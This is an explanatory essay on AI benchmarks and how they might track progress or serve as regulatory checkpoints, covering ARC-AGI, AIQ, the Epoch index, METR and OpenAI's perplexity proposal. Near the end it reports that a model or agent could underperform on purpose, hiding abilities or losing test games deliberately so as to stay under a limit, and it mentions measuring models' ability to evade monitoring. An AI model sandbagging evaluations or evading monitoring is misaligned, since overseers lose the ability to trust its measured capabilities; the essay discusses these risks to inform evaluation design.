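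Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies train each one because customers want them all. Results on existing benchmarks would look much the same in both worlds. The difference would appear on tasks that no company has worked on, where only a deep ability would still help.

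The post cites "Claudiness", the pattern of strong coding and weaker mathematics in Anthropic's models, as weak evidence for the contingent world. This evidence comes from models up to 2025.

Predicting a model's performance on one kind of task from its score on another can go badly wrong. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 92.0% on GSM8K, yet *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models of this kind struggled with tasks in constructed languages. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI notes that by the time its scores came out, the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

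Narrower predictions can work well. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated models' abilities from one mathematics benchmark, then predicted which questions they would answer correctly on another. Given a question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both benchmarks test mathematics, so the result supports claims only about other mathematics questions.

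### Why correlations don't add up to a chain

It is tempting to reach a distant conclusion through several short steps. Suppose that ARC-AGI-3 scores correlate at 0.7 with scores on a coding benchmark, and that the coding scores correlate at 0.7 with usefulness at a software company. The correlation between ARC-AGI-3 and usefulness could still be as low as

0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

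Two strong links are therefore compatible with no connection at all between the ends.

Reynolds gives an example of an application that fails even though its steps do well in separate studies. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant documents. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the application's draft memos. Both results are correct, but neither study measured how often the application fails to find an important case. This happens for 20% of requests, so one memo in five is defective.

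Companies have made similar unsupported inferences. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content on the grounds that the tools searched a trusted database. Reynolds cites an independent evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found invented content in more than 17% of responses from two leading products.

A company with a specific use in mind can test the system on a sample of its own work, as Riemer and Peter recommend, rather than infer its performance from a benchmark. This shows how well the system handles that sample, but it doesn't show that the original benchmark predicted the result.

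### Should evaluators give up on intelligence?

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure generality across tasks and drop the notion of intelligence. They reject the ideas that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability indefinitely and that an inner property called intelligence explains performance. They say that if overlapping demands between tasks can explain why scores correlate, intelligence adds nothing useful to the explanation.

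Their main empirical evidence is that models rank differently on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 than on LMArena, where people compare models' answers. This shows that ARC scores are a poor guide to what users prefer, but they could still be a good guide to how well models handle unfamiliar problems, because users may mostly ask for things that training has covered.

Like Hernández-Orallo, Dhar and colleagues also want to know how success varies with difficulty. Their second measure of generality is

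Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. Suppose agent A solves everything up to difficulty 1 and agent B everything up to difficulty 4, and neither solves anything harder. Γ is about 3.5 for A and about 0.43 for B. B can do everything A can and more, but by Γ it is only an eighth as general. Γ may describe how cleanly success falls off, but it can't replace a measure of how much a system can do.

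Defenders of Legg and Hutter can answer that universal intelligence already measures generality, because it averages an agent's reward over environments and assumes no inner property. If Q gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), Dhar and colleagues' formula equals Legg and Hutter's up to a constant factor. Dhar and colleagues also quote Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the generality view. The choice of Q remains in dispute. Legg and Hutter's choice depends on a reference machine, while Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample" without saying what it should represent.

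Chollet could reply differently, because an average over tasks ignores how much practice a system needed. If two systems are equally general under the first definition, his theory predicts that the one that needed less practice will do better on an unfamiliar kind of task. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that general intelligence means solving any new task independently, not having trained for a wide range of them.

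The average is enough for a buyer whose work will stay the same, so Dhar and colleagues have the stronger argument in that case. If the work will change, Chollet's concept is useful provided that a measure of learning efficiency improves on predictions made from the average alone, whether or not the concept is called intelligence. No study in this debate has yet tested whether such a measure improves predictions in this way.

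### Studies that would test the inference

A useful study would start with written predictions. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One was that adjusting for release date would reduce the main factor's share of the variation by at least 15 percentage points. The reduction was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed instead of lowering the threshold.

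Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more moves than people, even in games they solved. Astra's efficient play contradicted this prediction, so it counts against a specific belief about how AI differs from people, which a high score alone would not do.

Researchers should also decide in advance which results would leave the question open. In an invented example, Reynolds describes a law firm that accepts a defect rate of up to 3% in its memos and tests the claim that the rate is within that limit at 95% confidence. One defect in 200 memos supports the claim, because the upper confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%. Two defects leave the claim undecided, because the upper bound rises to 3.11%. Eighteen defects refute it, because the lower bound is 5.90%. The same rule could apply to a claim that a model will solve most games in a new format.

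Testers could deal with coverage by commissioning tasks after a developer has frozen a model. The developer could not have trained that model on the tasks or on imitations of them, although its training may still have covered the format. ARC-AGI-3's launch came close to this design. Claude Opus 4.6 already existed when the Foundation released the full set, but a preview had shown developers the format in 2025.

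Testing an older and a newer model together would reveal more. They might score 40% and 80% on a published test, but 35% and 45% on tasks written after both were frozen. The newer model's lead would then fall from 40 points to 10, which would suggest that much of the original lead came from training-data coverage. People would also need to take both tests, because the lead could shrink by a similar amount if the new tasks were much harder.

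The most direct evidence that success on a test carries over to other tasks would be a correlation between models' test scores and their later performance on unrelated work. Researchers would have to choose that work beforehand and compare many models. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. Versions of the same model share training data, so they would add less information than the same number of unrelated models. The models should also come from the same few months, so that general progress doesn't create the correlation.

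A new test would then have to predict the work better than an average of existing benchmarks does. Even established human tests may not predict how models behave. Reynolds describes a study in which Jung and colleagues ranked language models with psychological questionnaires and compared the rankings with the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower in the tasks.

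A study of this kind for ARC-AGI-3 would need to compare later work with the leading models' scores in the Standard harness, which still vary widely. When the models use their own companies' context features, their scores are now too close together to correlate with anything.

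## Using these tests to track progress toward superintelligence

Researchers who repeat one test over many years might learn how fast AI is improving and when to expect superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far surpasses people in most fields. After Legg's 2010 talk on AIQ, Bayesian Investor suggested plotting the best program's score each year alongside some smart humans' scores. The trend would show whether AI was improving steadily and roughly when it would pass the human level, which would help people prepare.

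Human scores on the AIQ test would have been hard to collect. Legg implied that a person would need a long time to finish it, and someone who tried a small part found some environments easy and others too hard to understand. Legg and Veness's paper and Vadinský's later studies ranked learning agents against each other rather than against people.

The blog post also raised a worry about genetic programming, which repeatedly makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best. The blogger expected that if developers used AIQ as the score, this process would produce superhuman and "almost certainly unfriendly" intelligence once computers were powerful enough. A milder form of the problem affects every test in regular use. Once developers select systems for their scores, the scores can rise even if other abilities don't.

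### What a checkpoint needs

A checkpoint is a test result that people agree on in advance to mark a stage of AI progress. Governments might agree, for example, to require outside audits of any model that scores above 85% on a certain test. Such a test has to meet four requirements:

- **A fixed scale.** A score of 60 has to mean the same in 2030 as in 2026.
- **Room above the human level.** Otherwise the test can't separate a system that matches people from one that far surpasses them.
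- **Resistance to targeting.** Developers should not be able to move the score without changing the ability behind it.
- **A link to abilities that matter**, such as doing research or evading human control.

AIQ meets the first requirement as long as testers keep the same language and settings. It does worse on the others because nobody knows the highest achievable score, developers can train on the public generator, and no one has shown that skill at short BF programs predicts anything people care about.

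### ARC-AGI's record as a signal

ARC Prize (2025) says ARC-AGI "pinpointed" the arrival of AI reasoning systems in 2024. The main evidence is the o3 preview's score of about 88% on ARC-AGI-1 that December, far above that year's contest record.

Other measures changed at around the same time, which makes it more likely that ARC-AGI-1 registered a real change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sped up by 40% in October. However, OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September, so the o3 result was not an early warning. ARC Prize also made its claim in hindsight. To use the test as a checkpoint, ARC Prize would have had to say beforehand what a score of 88% would mean.

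In July 2026, ARC-AGI-3 gave a misleading picture of the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls "scandalous" for a model so good at coding and agentic tasks. Yet Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. A government that relied on ARC-AGI-3 alone would have placed Sol far below an ordinary person and missed its ability to solve research problems.

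The official harness explains only part of the low score. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the public games.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attributes two mathematical results to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. According to the report, the results are OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Sol's record suggests that a model can do such research before it does well on ARC Prize's games, so a low score is not good evidence that a model lacks advanced abilities.

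A checkpoint also has to specify the harness. If regulators had set the checkpoint at 85% on the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra would have passed in September with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, no model had passed by early December, when the best score was 81.2%.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

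In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's statement as a historical claim, like dating the start of the smartphone era to the first smartphone. Such a claim may turn out to be right, but no test result today could refute it.

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, but noted that none of these tests is generally accepted. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation; the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home; and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and Astra had not been directly tested on some of the other proposed abilities.

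The test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage resembles a checkpoint because it had a pass mark from the start. They chose ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Astra's benchmark results varied too much to settle whether it is AGI. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

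ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. It expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

Within days of these claims, OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced it, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one model with what several did together. The episode also shows that if testers can examine only released models, a company may already have a system well past a checkpoint by the time a public model reaches it.

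### Scoring models against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* provides the threshold that Huang and Brockman left out. Its standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and gives each a weight of 10%:

AGI score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

Here each s is a model's score in one area, from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

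These two figures allow the kind of forecast Bayesian Investor had in mind. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, a model would reach 100% in early 2029. But two scores are too few to show whether progress is steady, and the remaining points may be harder or easier to gain than the earlier ones.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. *A Definition of AGI* identifies long-term memory storage as a critical deficit in current systems. A model with full marks in the other nine areas and no lasting memory would score 90%, but it could not learn a job over several months as a new employee does. A checkpoint based on this framework would need a minimum score for each area as well as for the total.

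The framework does not measure ability beyond the human level. A system that matches an educated adult in all ten areas scores 100%, the same as one that far surpasses every human expert.

### Why scores near 100% reveal little

Errors in a test can cap scores below 100%. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Two years later GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, less than four points higher, though models had improved greatly at other tasks in that time.

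ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule caps the credit a machine can earn for completing a level quickly. This cap makes sense for testing whether machines match people, but it prevents the score from measuring how far they surpass people.

A perfect score is also consistent with a wide range of failure rates. If a model finishes all 55 semi-private games, its true failure rate on similar games could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence, even if the games are independent. A model that fails once in 20 games and one that fails once in 1,000 could both get a perfect score.

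Cost can still distinguish systems that have the same score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. That ratio somewhat understates the human cost of a solved game, because many of the testers' attempts failed. Future models could do the same work for a tenth of the price, and tracking cost would show that improvement even if every score stayed at 100%.

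### Scales without a ceiling

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum. Its method, item response theory, comes from human testing. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how steeply scores rise. Take a as 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If it is 20 points above, it scores 88%, and if it is 40 points above, 98.2%. Another 20 points of capability then add only 1.5 percentage points, so the benchmark can barely register them. A harder benchmark can.

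The index can therefore continue only as long as somebody keeps producing harder benchmarks. It also inherits their faults. For example, if developers train on similar tasks, the index rises with the scores. A ten-point gain has no meaning by itself, so anyone using the index for a checkpoint still has to find out what models can do at each level. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version, which adds the company's internal benchmarks.

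METR's scale is easier to interpret. It estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before a model's success rate drops to a set level, such as 50%. An hour means the same every year, and the scale has no upper limit. But people have to be timed doing the tasks, which becomes expensive for work that lasts months and impossible for problems that nobody has solved.

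Tests derived from the theory of computation don't need people to set their difficulty, and the anytime test can keep raising its complexity level for as long as the agent succeeds. Their weakness is again that high scores may not reflect useful abilities.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

The ARC-AGI series has no fixed scale, because a new test replaces each one that models master. Models have mastered each test faster than the last. It took five years for a model to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, 11 months for one to score 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months for one to score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. These times don't directly measure the speed of AI progress, since the tests differ in difficulty and developers now pay much more attention to them.

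The series also has a narrower aim than tracking superintelligence. ARC Prize wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines by comparison with people. If the gap closes, the series will have nothing left to measure unless ARC Prize changes its aim.

ARC-AGI-4 may start such a change. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and is aiming at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. In September ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation and have sketched how their search program might approach it.

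Scoring inventions is difficult because an answer key can contain only ideas that somebody has already had. One solution is to use problems whose results a computer can check, such as finding a faster algorithm. Scores could then exceed the human level, since a model could beat the best known solution by any margin. But testers would also have to judge whether the idea was new. A model that recalls an obscure method can look inventive, so training-data coverage would be harder to detect than in a grid puzzle.

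### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no puzzles, games or human baseline. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and that later stages mainly put that intelligence to use. This resembles the argument for SuperARC, since a good predictor is also a good compressor.

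To measure prediction, testers give the model a text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = −average of ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

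According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this figure since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has used internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a paragraph proposing "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

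Some earlier research supports the link between loss and ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size. But those models shared the same training data, architecture and tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens), unlike models from competing companies.

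OpenAI's own loss curve can miss large changes in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Reasoning models arrived during the flat period, and ARC-AGI-1 scores reflected this change more clearly than any other. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore not correspond to a known danger.

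### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the loss by adjusting how they train the model or format the evaluation. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

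oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures from Kaplan's post. The last column is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Approximate loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks below both reasoning models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

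Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. It uses 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Progress under a limit would thus continue at about half its usual speed, though the share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. Progress could also be faster than this estimate, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

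Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to measure, and no agreed test exists for either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants to know how much of the work of building new models is done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

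### When a low score is an advantage

Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, so the main threat there is training-data coverage, but a limit gives them a reason to make a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

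Auditors would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Subtler cases are harder to judge. For example, a company might have reasons unrelated to the limit for switching to a training method that doesn't predict the next token.

Other tests would have the same problem if governments used them as limits. An agent could lose games in ARC-AGI-3 on purpose. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe feared something similar, that agents would fail deliberately to get easier tasks. Perplexity has some advantage because testers measure it on the raw model, before the training that teaches it to pursue goals. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

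Comparing losses between companies is a separate problem, but an easier one to fix. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same loss. The companies also use different test texts, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

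Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset. Like the organisers of a hidden test set, that party would have to choose between sending the text to the companies, which could then train on it and lower their models' loss on it, and keeping it private, which would require the companies to let outsiders run their unreleased models. Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, includes outside checks.
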